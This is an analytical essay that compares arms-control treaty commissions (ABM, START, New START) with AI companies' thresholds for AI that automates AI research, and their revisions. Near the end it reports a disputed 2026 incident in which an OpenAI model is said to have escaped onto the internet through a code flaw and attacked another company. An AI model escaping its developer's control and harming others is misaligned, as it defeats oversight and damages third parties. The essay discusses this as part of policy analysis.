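### What the administration conceded

In 1993 the administration described the talks as an effort to "clarify" the treaty, which would not need the Senate's consent. By 1996 it had acknowledged that even the agreement on slower interceptors would be a substantive change to the treaty. It then argued that majorities in both houses could approve the change, and suggested that they already had, because the agreement used the target limits that Congress had written into law.

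The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress could authorise the president to modify a treaty substantially if the other parties agreed. It noted that the Senate's own 1988 condition on treaty interpretation had allowed for approval by statute. The legal principle was sound enough, but applying it to this case was a stretch, because Congress had set figures for target missiles and the negotiators had added an interceptor speed and other terms that Congress had not considered. In March 1997 the administration dropped the argument and promised to submit the agreements to the Senate.

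The Clinton administration resisted longer before agreeing to send the Senate a companion document, the memorandum on succession. This memorandum made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joint successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty, and the agreements on interceptors could take effect only when it did. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Legislative Provision Regarding ABM Treaty* (1996) argued that deciding who inherits a dissolved country's obligations was part of "interpreting" and "implementing" a treaty, which was the president's job. It added that diplomats had handled earlier break-ups, such as the end of Austria-Hungary, without treating the treaties as new ones.

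Warner replied that each new party would have a veto in the commission. Amending the treaty had required the agreement of two governments, and would now require the agreement of all five. The memorandum preserved the limits on weapons, as the administration said, but it made the treaty harder to change, which was a loss for a country that might want to change it.

The Senate won through a different treaty in May 1997, when the administration urgently needed its consent to a document revising the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The Senate attached a condition requiring the president to seek its consent to any agreement that added parties to the ABM Treaty or changed the meaning of "national territory" in it, as Clinton's certification confirms (White House, 1997). The memorandum did both, because it redefined the Soviet Union's territory as the combined territory of the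 four successors.

The administration did not have the votes to defeat the condition. In a message of 15 May, Clinton still maintained that the memorandum made no substantive change, but he agreed to submit it (White House, 1997).

### The Duma's condition and the end of the treaty

Clinton planned to send everything to the Senate after Russia's parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads. Russian officials did not want to reduce their missiles while the United States built defences against those that remained.

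The Duma, Russia's lower house, approved START II in April 2000 but made its entry into force conditional on American ratification of the 1997 agreements (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The New START Treaty*, 2010). The Senate could now stop START II by rejecting the agreements on missile defence or by never voting on them. Opponents of the ABM Treaty had little reason to approve agreements designed to preserve it, and a minority of senators could block consent.

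Clinton never submitted the package. He was trying to negotiate further treaty changes to allow a limited defence of the whole country. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never entered into force.

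The dispute over the commission's powers kept the agreements out of force for the four years in which they might have been useful, but it did not cause the withdrawal. Bush wanted a nationwide defence, which the treaty banned under any interpretation, so no definition of a theatre interceptor would have satisfied him.

### What international law allows

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for interpreting treaties. The United States has not ratified it, but the Justice Department's lawyers cited it as a statement of customary law. Under Article 31(3)(a), an interpreter must take into account any later agreement in which the parties settle what the treaty means or how to apply it. The 1978 Agreed Statement is a clear example.

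Under Article 31(3)(b), later practice in applying the treaty also counts if it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means. Conduct alone is not enough, so the Soviet Union's removal of the net from a missile silo in 1977, for example, did not establish agreement on what the concealment rule meant.

In 2018 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted a set of conclusions on these two paragraphs. Several of them matter for a consultative commission:

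- A later agreement can narrow or widen the range of possible interpretations of a treaty, or otherwise determine what that range is.
- An agreement on interpretation does not have to be legally binding in itself, but the parties must know of the shared understanding and accept it.
- Later agreements and practice can help to show whether the parties meant a term to have a meaning that could evolve over time.
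- The law presumes that parties who agree on how to apply a treaty intend to interpret it, not to amend or modify it.
- States have not generally recognised that practice alone can amend a treaty.

The presumption helps a commission whose agreement is close to the line between interpretation and amendment. It would have given a lawyer some reason to treat the 1997 agreements as interpretation, since they were presented as applying Article VI and expressly left the 1978 definition unchanged. But the presumption can be rebutted by evidence, and it doesn't determine what a national legislature must accept.

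The distinction between interpretation and amendment also matters less in international law than in domestic law. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement, so an agreement that goes beyond interpretation may still be valid as an amendment if every party consents. Koplow, in *When Is an Amendment Not an Amendment?* (1992), wrote that states could generally change their commitments however they liked, provided they were reasonably clear about it and all of them agreed. He also predicted that the next major constitutional fight over arms control would be about changes made without the Senate.

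A legislature has good reason to care whether commissioners are interpreting a treaty or amending it. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. If commissioners accept a new obligation that the legislature never approved, other countries may expect the government to meet it while the legislature refuses to fund it.

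### Three questions for telling them apart

An agreement is an interpretation if it chooses among meanings that the treaty's words could reasonably have. It goes too far if it forbids something that no reasonable reading forbade, or permits something that every reasonable reading forbade. The Senate's 1988 condition adds a domestic check, which is whether the new meaning fits what the legislature understood when it gave its consent. Together these give a test with three questions:

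1. Does the text add an obligation that no reasonable reading of the treaty contained?
2. Does it remove an obligation that every reasonable reading contained?
3. Would the legislature that approved the treaty recognise the result as what it approved?

If the treaty assigned the commission to write certain rules, new duties in those rules are not evidence that the commission amended the treaty, because the legislature approved that task along with the treaty.

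A change can matter to the legislature without altering the treaty's text, so the legislature's understanding has to be considered separately. In 1996 the parties to the CFE Treaty redrew a map showing where special limits on forces applied. The US administration's lawyers decided this was not a formal amendment, because the map was not part of the treaty. But the Senate had consented on the basis of the old map. The administration therefore accepted that it needed approval from Congress, as national security adviser Sandy Berger explained in a letter in the Congressional Record (1997). When the Senate considered the change, it said that later adjustments to the map would need its consent unless they were "solely of a minor administrative or technical nature".

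Here is how the test applies to the commission's agreements of 1974, 1978 and 1997:

| Text | Adds an obligation? | Removes an obligation? | Would the legislature recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 dismantling procedures | Yes, but the commission had the task of writing them | No | Yes |
| 1978 Agreed Statement | A little, through the rules on where radars could stand | Probably not | Doubtful |
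| 1997 statement on slower interceptors | A little, through notices and exchanges of information | Yes, in some cases | No |
| 1997 statement on faster interceptors | Yes | Perhaps | No |

The 1974 procedures imposed new deadlines, but Congress had approved agreements that called for such procedures. They pass the test easily.

The 1978 statement is harder to classify than the two governments' treatment of it suggests. It defined "tested in an ABM mode" by choosing one reasonable meaning of an undefined phrase. It also dropped part of the American statement of 1972, but this did not remove an agreed obligation, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American statement. The Senate, however, had received that statement along with the treaty, and under the standard it adopted in 1988 it could have argued that the executive branch had changed its explanation of the treaty.

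The 1997 statement on slower interceptors mainly removed restrictions. Article VI banned giving a theatre defence the capability to counter strategic missiles, whether or not anyone had tested it. The statement's safe harbour exempted a system on the basis of its tests, even if it could in fact stop some strategic missiles. Supporters of the treaty objected at the time because a defence that works against targets at 5 kilometres per second does not suddenly stop working at 7. The parties declared they had not changed the 1978 definition, but a system in the safe harbour no longer had to be checked against it. The limit on target speed was two and a half times the speed Foster had given the Senate in 1972.

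For faster interceptors, the clearest change was the absolute limit on targets. The preamble may also have loosened the treaty, because it accepted theatre defences that posed no "realistic threat" to another party's strategic force as a whole. Critics pointed out that Article VI banned giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile.

The original American proposal of 1993 would have done better on the first question, because it would have specified which interceptors the treaty covered without creating new bans or duties. Russia had no reason to accept that definition without something in return, and most of what it obtained was new obligations. This problem will often arise in a commission that decides only by agreement, because a party that dislikes a definition can ask for a concession. The more the definition matters, the more likely the concession is to go beyond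 what the legislature approved.

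## The START and New START commissions, 1991 to 2026

The negotiators of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) tried to leave much less for their commission to define. They wrote long definitions into the text, exchanged databases of their weapons and let inspectors check the entries. New START, signed in 2010, kept this approach in a simpler form. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) dealt mostly with equipment and procedures, but it faced two serious disputes about what the treaty covered and settled neither. Russia stopped attending more than three years before the treaty expired in February 2026.

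### START and its commission

START limited each side to 1,600 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with no more than 6,000 warheads. Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. The Trident II submarine missile, for example, counted as eight warheads even if the US Navy had loaded fewer. *New START* (Pifer, 2010) reports that these rules counted more than 5,900 US warheads in July 2009, when the United States deployed about 2,200. Despite this gap, both sides could calculate the count in the same way.

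The treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) dealt with questions the text left open. Under the State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Protocol*, a party could ask for a special session to raise a concern and propose a way to resolve it, such as a site visit. The other party had to reply within seven days. By October 2009 the commission had reached its 56th agreement, on ending American monitoring at a Russian missile factory in Votkinsk, according to a diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009).

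START had five parties after the Soviet Union broke up, and all five had to consent to an agreement before it took effect. To avoid long waits, they could observe an agreement temporarily if it did not alter any party's rights or obligations under the treaty.

Many of the JCIC's questions were small. START described certain joints on the American B-1 bomber, where weapon pylons could attach, as "covered by a process equivalent to welding". Inspectors needed to know what to look for, so the United States explained, in a clarification published by the Defense Department, that they would see painted oblong and circular covers, and promised to give notice if it changed them. This gave the phrase an operational definition without either side having to give anything up.

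A larger question about four American submarines was still open when START expired. By 2008 the US Navy had converted them to carry up to 154 conventional cruise missiles each. Because it had not used the treaty's conversion procedures, START still counted 24 ballistic missile launchers on each submarine, or 96 in all, as Miasnikov (2023) explains in *Strategic conventional arms deadlocks and solutions*. The two countries dealt with this by writing simpler conversion procedures into New START. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that the JCIC also met in November 2008 to discuss extending START, but that the parties could not agree on what to do.

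START gave the JCIC one question about future technology. For most new types of missile, negotiators had set a minimum warhead count. The parties would take 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight, divide it by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, and round down. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 150 kilograms would count as at least five warheads (800 ÷ 150 ≈ 5.3). If the front of the missile had "a fundamentally new design", the JCIC would have to agree whether this rule applied. The treaty text, which Equipo Nizkor reproduces, provided a rule for the period before the commission agreed, so a deadlock would not have left the new missile without one.

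### Ninety definitions

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side declared how many warheads its missiles actually carried, whereas START had assigned a fixed number to each missile type. Inspectors could choose one missile at a base and count its warheads. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year.

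The first part of the treaty's Protocol defines 90 terms, some of which concern particular weapons. "Air-launched cruise missile", for example, covers only types tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December 1986. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the negotiators chose that date to exclude the American Tomahawk, a naval missile that had flown from an aircraft before then.

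The parties could still argue about the words inside a definition. New START counted "silo training launchers", which it defined as full-scale launchers used for training. The United States had four silos for training at its missile bases and had reported them under START. Under New START it called them "training silos" and left them out, arguing that a silo that cannot launch a missile is not full-scale. Russia objected that the treaty contained no such category. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START controversies* (2018), an independent analysis, mostly agreed with the United States and suggested a visit to check the facts.

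A detailed text could also leave things out. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* criticized the treaty for not mentioning missiles launched from trains, which START had covered.

### What the BCC could change

Article XII of New START created the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), and Part Six of the Protocol set its rules. It had to meet at least twice a year, in Geneva, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Its discussions were confidential, but its written agreements were public unless the commission decided to keep them secret. The earlier Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) had kept even its procedures for dismantling missiles secret for years.

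The BCC's tasks included resolving compliance questions and agreeing on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". Under Article XV, it could also change the wording of the Protocol without ratification, provided that the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Any change beyond that was an amendment and had to be ratified.

The definitions were in the Protocol, so the commission could in theory have rewritten them, but many of them determined what counted towards the limits. If the delegations had agreed to count an empty submarine tube as deployed, for instance, a country close to the limit of 700 would have had to remove missiles elsewhere. The treaty thus contained its own line between interpretation and amendment, but it left the two governments to decide on which side a particular change fell.

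This worried some American conservatives. Christopher Ford, who later worked on weapons of mass destruction at the National Security Council, pointed out in *"New START" and Missile Defense* (2010) that the commission would discuss how to tell missile defence interceptors from the missiles the treaty limited. The commission was also tasked with preserving the treaty's "viability and effectiveness", the same words the preamble used about the effect of missile defences on each side's nuclear forces. Ford thought this wording might bring future American defences before the commission. He also noticed that the commission's powers were set out in the Protocol, so it could change the text that defined them. Stephen Hadley, who had been President George W. Bush's national security adviser, called the commission's power "troubling" and urged the Senate to forbid its use.

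Two weeks after Ford's essay, the State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) addressed these concerns. The department promised that the BCC could "in no way" make changes that affected substantive rights and obligations. The delegations could negotiate an amendment there, but it would go to the Senate like a treaty. As precedents, the department cited minor JCIC agreements, such as one on who could meet inspectors at the airport.

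This answered the legal worry fairly well, though it relied on the executive branch to recognise a substantive change, which had taken the Clinton administration several years in the 1990s. But Russia could not impose a limit on American missile defences through a commission that needed American consent. Ford's real fear was that an American president might agree to one. Ford conceded that, judging by earlier commissions, paralysis was more likely than collusion, and this proved correct.

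The Senate consented to New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with a long list of conditions. None of them barred the BCC from changing the Protocol, which the commission later did. One condition required a report every January on Russian compliance, including a list of any conversion procedures that Russia had demonstrated in the BCC and that remained ambiguous. The most serious dispute, however, turned out to be about American conversions.

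### The eight agreements

The Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012) began with two agreements on telemetry from missile tests. It signed six more by the end of 2017. All eight took effect on the day of signature.

| Agreement | Date | Subject | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2012 | Demonstrations of equipment for playing back telemetry | The treaty as a whole |
| 2 | February 2012 | How much of a flight the telemetry had to cover | The treaty as a whole |
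| 3 | September 2012 | Buying each other's playback equipment | Additional measure |
| 4 | September 2012 | Seals on containers for radiation detectors | Additional measure |
| 5 | February 2014 | Measuring the covers over Trident II warheads | Additional measure |
| 6 | October 2015 | A new deadline for the yearly talks on telemetry | Change to the Protocol |
| 7 | April 2017 | A new list of American radiation detectors, and rules on access to them | Change to the Protocol |
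| 8 | October 2017 | Dates for exchanging data in 2018 | Change to the Protocol |

Agreement 5 shows how precise the commission could be. During an inspection, the Americans put a cover over the front of a Trident missile to hide details of the warheads. Russian inspectors wanted to be sure that the cover sat where it had during a demonstration in 2005. Under the agreement, the Americans measured the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor twice, and the inspectors averaged the two readings. The average had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark, which was 23 centimetres for one kind of cover and 24 for the other.

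The commission reached the last three of its eight agreements after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so poor relations did not stop its technical work. But none of the eight settled a dispute about what counted towards the treaty's limits.

### Bombers and submarine tubes

In April 2014 the United States had 886 launchers and bombers that counted towards the limit of 800. To eliminate most of the excess, it planned to disable four launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Plans Balanced Cuts to Nuclear Launchers Under Treaty With Russia*, 2014). It also removed the nuclear role of 30 B-52H bombers in its active fleet (Scappatura and Tanter, *After New START*, 2026). Together, the two measures covered the excess of 86. Russia later put the number of converted B-52Hs at 41. That figure probably included aircraft in storage, because the Air Force Reserve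 Command had announced plans to convert 12 stored B-52Hs too.

Under the Protocol, a party could remove a launcher from the count by making it incapable of using ballistic missiles, or a bomber by making it incapable of using nuclear weapons. The other party had to be able to "confirm the results". If the procedure was ambiguous, the party that carried it out had to give a demonstration, but the Protocol did not require the demonstration to convince the other party.

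The Navy removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube and bolted the tube covers shut. On the bombers, technicians removed a connection box and a switch that enables nuclear weapons, fitted a plate to block the switch, and capped the wiring. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* describes a 2018 Russian letter that listed these steps.

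In February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, Russia announced that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of using nuclear weapons. Its main objection was that the United States could reverse the conversions. The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes as long as the treaty was in force.

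The disagreement affected whether the United States was within the limits. Data from the U.S. government (2019) put the U.S. total at exactly 800 on 1 March 2019. If the 56 tubes and 41 bombers still counted, the total was 897.

Interfax (2018) reported that Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told a journal that the United States could put up to 2,000 warheads back on the converted weapons. That looks too high. A Trident missile carries at most eight warheads, so the 56 converted tubes could add 448. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for all its bombers. Even if the converted B-52Hs carried all 800, the total would be 1,248.

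The text favoured the Americans on the choice of method. It listed several procedures for submarine tubes and let the converting party choose. That party could make the tube too small for a missile, which would have been hard to reverse, but it could instead remove launch equipment. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces at first said that Russia probably had a good case, then said the case was weaker after a reader pointed out this list. It added that the negotiators had kept the procedures loose partly because Russia had complained about the cost of the stricter ones in START.

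Russia's case on confirmation was better, because a right to confirm a result means little if the other party can declare the matter closed. Before the bomber conversions began, an American general, William Chambers, told reporters that the method "has to be approved by both parties", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Chambers was not giving a legal opinion, but evidently at least one senior officer understood the rule that way. Acton and Vaddi, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought that the United States had acted in good faith but would probably have complained if the roles were reversed.

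The delegations discussed the conversions in the BCC for years without agreeing on a procedure. In 2017 the governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement but never issued it. A Russian official said in 2018 that Russia would discuss extending New START only when the United States fully complied with it. In February 2021 Russia agreed to a five-year extension with the dispute unresolved, evidently because it valued the limits on American forces more than a solution.

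Later events gave Russia's complaint more weight. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the converted submarine tubes. Work was to begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty expired, so it would not have broken New START. The Federation of American Scientists expected the work to take several months, if not years. But the American reply had depended on inspections under the treaty, and the tubes could outlast it.

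### "New kinds" of weapon

New START distinguished new *types* of weapon from new *kinds*. A new type was a new model of something the treaty already defined, such as an intercontinental missile, and it counted automatically. A new kind was an offensive weapon of strategic range that fitted none of the definitions. Article V allowed a party to raise the question in the BCC if it believed that a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging, but the treaty defined neither "new kind" nor "strategic offensive arm".

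This clause is the closest nuclear parallel to an AI research automation trigger, because it made a commission responsible for applying a treaty to technology that the drafters could not yet describe.

The definitions left plenty of room for new kinds of weapons. A ballistic missile had to follow a ballistic path, like that of a thrown stone, for most of its flight, while a cruise missile had to be self-propelled and use aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. A weapon that is boosted to high speed by a rocket and then glides most of the way without an engine arguably fits neither definition.

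In 2010 the United States wanted to keep such weapons out of the treaty if they carried conventional warheads. Its negotiators told the Russians that it would not consider future non-nuclear systems to be "new kinds" unless they met the treaty's existing definitions. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* also said that if Russia disagreed, the country deploying the weapon would have to try to resolve the matter in the BCC but would not have to delay deployment during the talks.

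In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons that tested the clause, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Poseidon is neither a missile nor a bomber. Burevestnik matches the definition of a cruise missile, but New START limited cruise missiles only indirectly, by counting the heavy bombers that carried them. Russia maintained that its new weapons were exempt, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*.

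American officials did not seriously dispute that the text left a gap. In May 2019 two of them told the Senate that the treaty's limits would not cover some of the strategic weapons Russia was developing, according to the Congressional Research Service. General John Hyten, who commanded American strategic forces, suggested expanding New START to cover them. Some analysts wanted to refuse an extension unless Russia agreed to count the weapons under the treaty. Others saw no need to hurry, since most of the weapons would not enter service until the late 2020s. The BCC stopped meeting without reaching agreement on any of the weapons.

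Even if the delegations had agreed that Poseidon was a new kind of arm, they would still have had to decide whether each drone counted as one warhead, what counted as its launcher, when it became subject to the treaty and how inspectors could check it. Acton and Vaddi's proposal for long-range nuclear gliders launched from ships and submarines shows how specific such an agreement might be. They suggested that the two countries treat the gliders as a new kind of arm that counted under the treaty. To make checking easier, neither country would put them on vessels that carried similar non-nuclear weapons.

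It is unclear whether the BCC could have done this without ratification. Its mandate allowed it to resolve whether the treaty applied to a new kind of arm, which suggests the Senate had already approved such decisions. But a new counting rule would have affected what each country could deploy, and the State Department had promised that the BCC would not change substantive obligations.

The clause also gave Russia little reason to agree, because without an agreement it could go on developing the new weapons without counting them towards its limits. START had handled the term "fundamentally new design" better, by providing a rule that applied until the JCIC decided. A similar default in New START could have counted a disputed weapon until the parties agreed otherwise. But the United States would probably have resisted such a rule in 2010, because the rule could have covered its own conventional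 weapons.

### Suspension and expiry

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The BCC held its last session in October 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine the following February, and in August 2022 it refused to let American inspectors return. The delegations were due to discuss inspections in Cairo from the end of November, but Russia postponed that session shortly beforehand and never set a new date.

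In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. Russia linked its return to the United States ending its support for Ukraine, and wanted future talks to include the British and French arsenals. The United States held that the suspension had no legal effect and in March proposed an emergency session of the BCC. Russia promptly refused, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

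The parties could exchange telemetry only after agreeing in the BCC on the number of launches to cover, so the exchanges stopped when the BCC did not meet. Russia also stopped sending data and notifications. As countermeasures, the United States withheld its own data from March 2023 and its notifications from June.

Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, and it continued to announce missile tests under a separate 1988 agreement. The State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might at times have slightly exceeded it. Without inspections, American intelligence could rule out a large violation but not a small one. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise to keep to the limits and declined to discuss the American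 doubts.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not reply formally. Negotiators talked through the night before the deadline, and *The Aftermath* cites an Axios report that the two sides might keep observing the limits. Neither president had approved an arrangement when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The BCC ended with it, and the two governments had not agreed on a successor.

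### Faults in the commission and in the relationship

A commission that decides by agreement can't work if one government refuses to meet, and no change to the BCC's procedures would have brought the Russian delegation back in 2023. The Protocol already required two sessions a year, and the United States invoked that rule without success. The US countermeasures put some pressure on Russia but also left both sides with less information.

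The war does not explain the conversion dispute in the same way, because the United States had announced its plans in 2014 and the commission had several years of fairly normal meetings in which to deal with them. The main fault was in the Protocol, which gave Russia a right to confirm each conversion but did not specify what would count as confirmation or what would happen if Russia was not satisfied. The United States could keep its tubes out of the count and Russia could keep objecting, so neither had to compromise. If the treaty had required both sides to accept a demonstration on the first submarine before the other 13 counted as converted, the United States would have had a strong reason to find a method Russia could accept, but Russia could have abused such a rule by refusing every method.

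The "new kind" clause had both problems. Its wording left the status quo in place during a disagreement, and the commission had stopped meeting by the time the Russian weapons were approaching service.

The SCC had continued to meet during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, when relations were also very bad. At the time, both governments mostly treated arms control as separate from their other disputes. Ryabkov rejected that separation in 2023, saying that Russia could not discuss only the issues that interested the United States. China similarly suspended strategic stability talks with the United States in 2024 because of American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan, neither of which was a subject of the talks.

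## AI research automation triggers and the talks about them, 2023 to 2026

No treaty yet contains an AI research automation trigger, but some AI companies have put similar clauses in their voluntary safety policies. These policies call for stronger precautions when AI reaches certain levels of capability, one of which concerns AI that does AI research. Each company interprets its own policy, but the policies are still useful evidence because the companies have had to apply the wording to real systems and in some cases have rewritten it.

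### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each use two tests: whether AI could replace the researchers, and whether progress has sped up. The table gives Anthropic's wording of July 2026, the highest level in OpenAI's framework of April 2025, and the wording Google DeepMind adopted in February 2025.

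| Company | Replacement test | Acceleration test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | A "superhuman research-scientist" agent exists | A model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Progress is substantially faster than in the past |

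If automation tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would probably be past its acceleration threshold, while OpenAI would still be well short of its own. The replacement tests are also hard to compare. In Google's test, "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. Anthropic's test depends on what its models "would be able to" do, so the company could cross the threshold while all its researchers were still at work.

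Anthropic explains how to count a doubling in the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double that rate, one year brings two normal years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). But the company must also judge whether it is "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, and whether the trend seems likely to accelerate further. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

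Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions on its risk assessments. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The two propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. If a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information, outside reviewers must comment, but they cannot overrule the company.

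OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, but its leadership decides. Google DeepMind also relies on internal councils. Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually determine which companies must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough. It also wants countries to align their standards of evidence.

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. If it builds a model past the AI research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can show that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show this, it will delay until it matches their precautions. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met. A government would need similar information about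 foreign developers before it accepted restraints that depended on theirs.

### How the wording aged

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, had no separate threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024, for systems that could "significantly advance AI development". In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels (Anthropic, 2026). The lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

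Less than a year later, the lower level was already hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had made itself less dependent on that judgement by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

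Two weeks after that decision, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI systems improve, or only doubling the productivity of researchers. The two differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning.

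By July, the question had also come up of whether AI that only offsets a slowdown meets the acceleration test. Suppose a chip shortage would have limited a year's progress to a threefold gain, but AI tools raised it to ninefold. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. But if the fastest earlier rate was also ninefold a year, the overall pace would not have risen. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the test, because such a trend might continue without speeding up. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

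Anthropic's answer suits a company trying to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. A government worried about people losing oversight of AI research might want the opposite answer, since AI would be doing much of the work either way. Two governments with these different worries could accept the same clause in 2026 and discover their disagreement only during a chip shortage.

Anthropic changed the AI research threshold four times in the 21 months after introducing it, including three times within five months in 2026. The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) was much slower, taking almost four years after the first American complaint to define "tested in an ABM mode". Anthropic could move quickly because it needed nobody else's consent. It made the changes in response to specific questions, which suggests that people found the gaps by applying the words to cases, not by drafting more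 carefully at the start.

Anthropic's description of the April changes recalls the dispute over interpretation and amendment. In its changelog, the company calls them "mostly clarificatory" and not significant changes to substance, but says the new account of the threshold "involves some substantive changes" to reflect the original intent. An earlier revision also combined clarification with change. After finishing a round of tests three days past a three-month deadline in 2024, Anthropic clarified how to count the interval and lengthened it to six months. A company can do both at once, but if a treaty commission lengthened a deadline this way, a legislature could fairly object that this was an amendment.

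Google DeepMind replaced a numerical example with more general wording. Its first framework, in May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. The February 2025 version compared progress with "historical rates" but did not specify how much faster it had to be. Anthropic had made the opposite change, replacing "significantly" with a doubling.

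OpenAI changed its wording less often. Its first framework, in December 2023, covered AI research under the broader category of model autonomy, and the 2025 version gave self-improvement its own category. In a separate document on its legal obligations, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

The wording stayed the same, but its meaning remained unsettled. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the company has no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from existing systems that are superhuman at narrower tasks. It also notes that outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks but not for self-improvement. It recommends that independent evaluators decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

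In July 2026, outside experts disagreed about whether a cybersecurity incident had met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, an OpenAI model had escaped onto the internet through an unknown flaw in the company's code and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that one expert thought a model might have to find a more severe kind of flaw, such as one giving deep control over an operating system. Wildeford said that if the incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The experts were arguing mainly about what the threshold meant, as the American and Soviet delegations had about the SS-19 missile.

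### Laws, letters and compacts

The proposals for governments are less detailed than the companies' policies. In November 2026, Amodei outlined possible American legislation that included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new frontier model in its own AI research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as a first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this wait could grow over time.

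A waiting period avoids some of the difficulty of a trigger, because it starts with each new model and nobody has to decide whether AI has automated research. But drafters would still need to specify which models and uses it covered. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment, which begins after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

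It is unclear when training ends, because developers keep refining a model after the main run. The "frontier" could mean the company's own best model or the best in the industry. A model may also be better than its predecessor only at programming. Research on how to control AI systems can also make them more capable, so a developer could describe much useful work as safety research.

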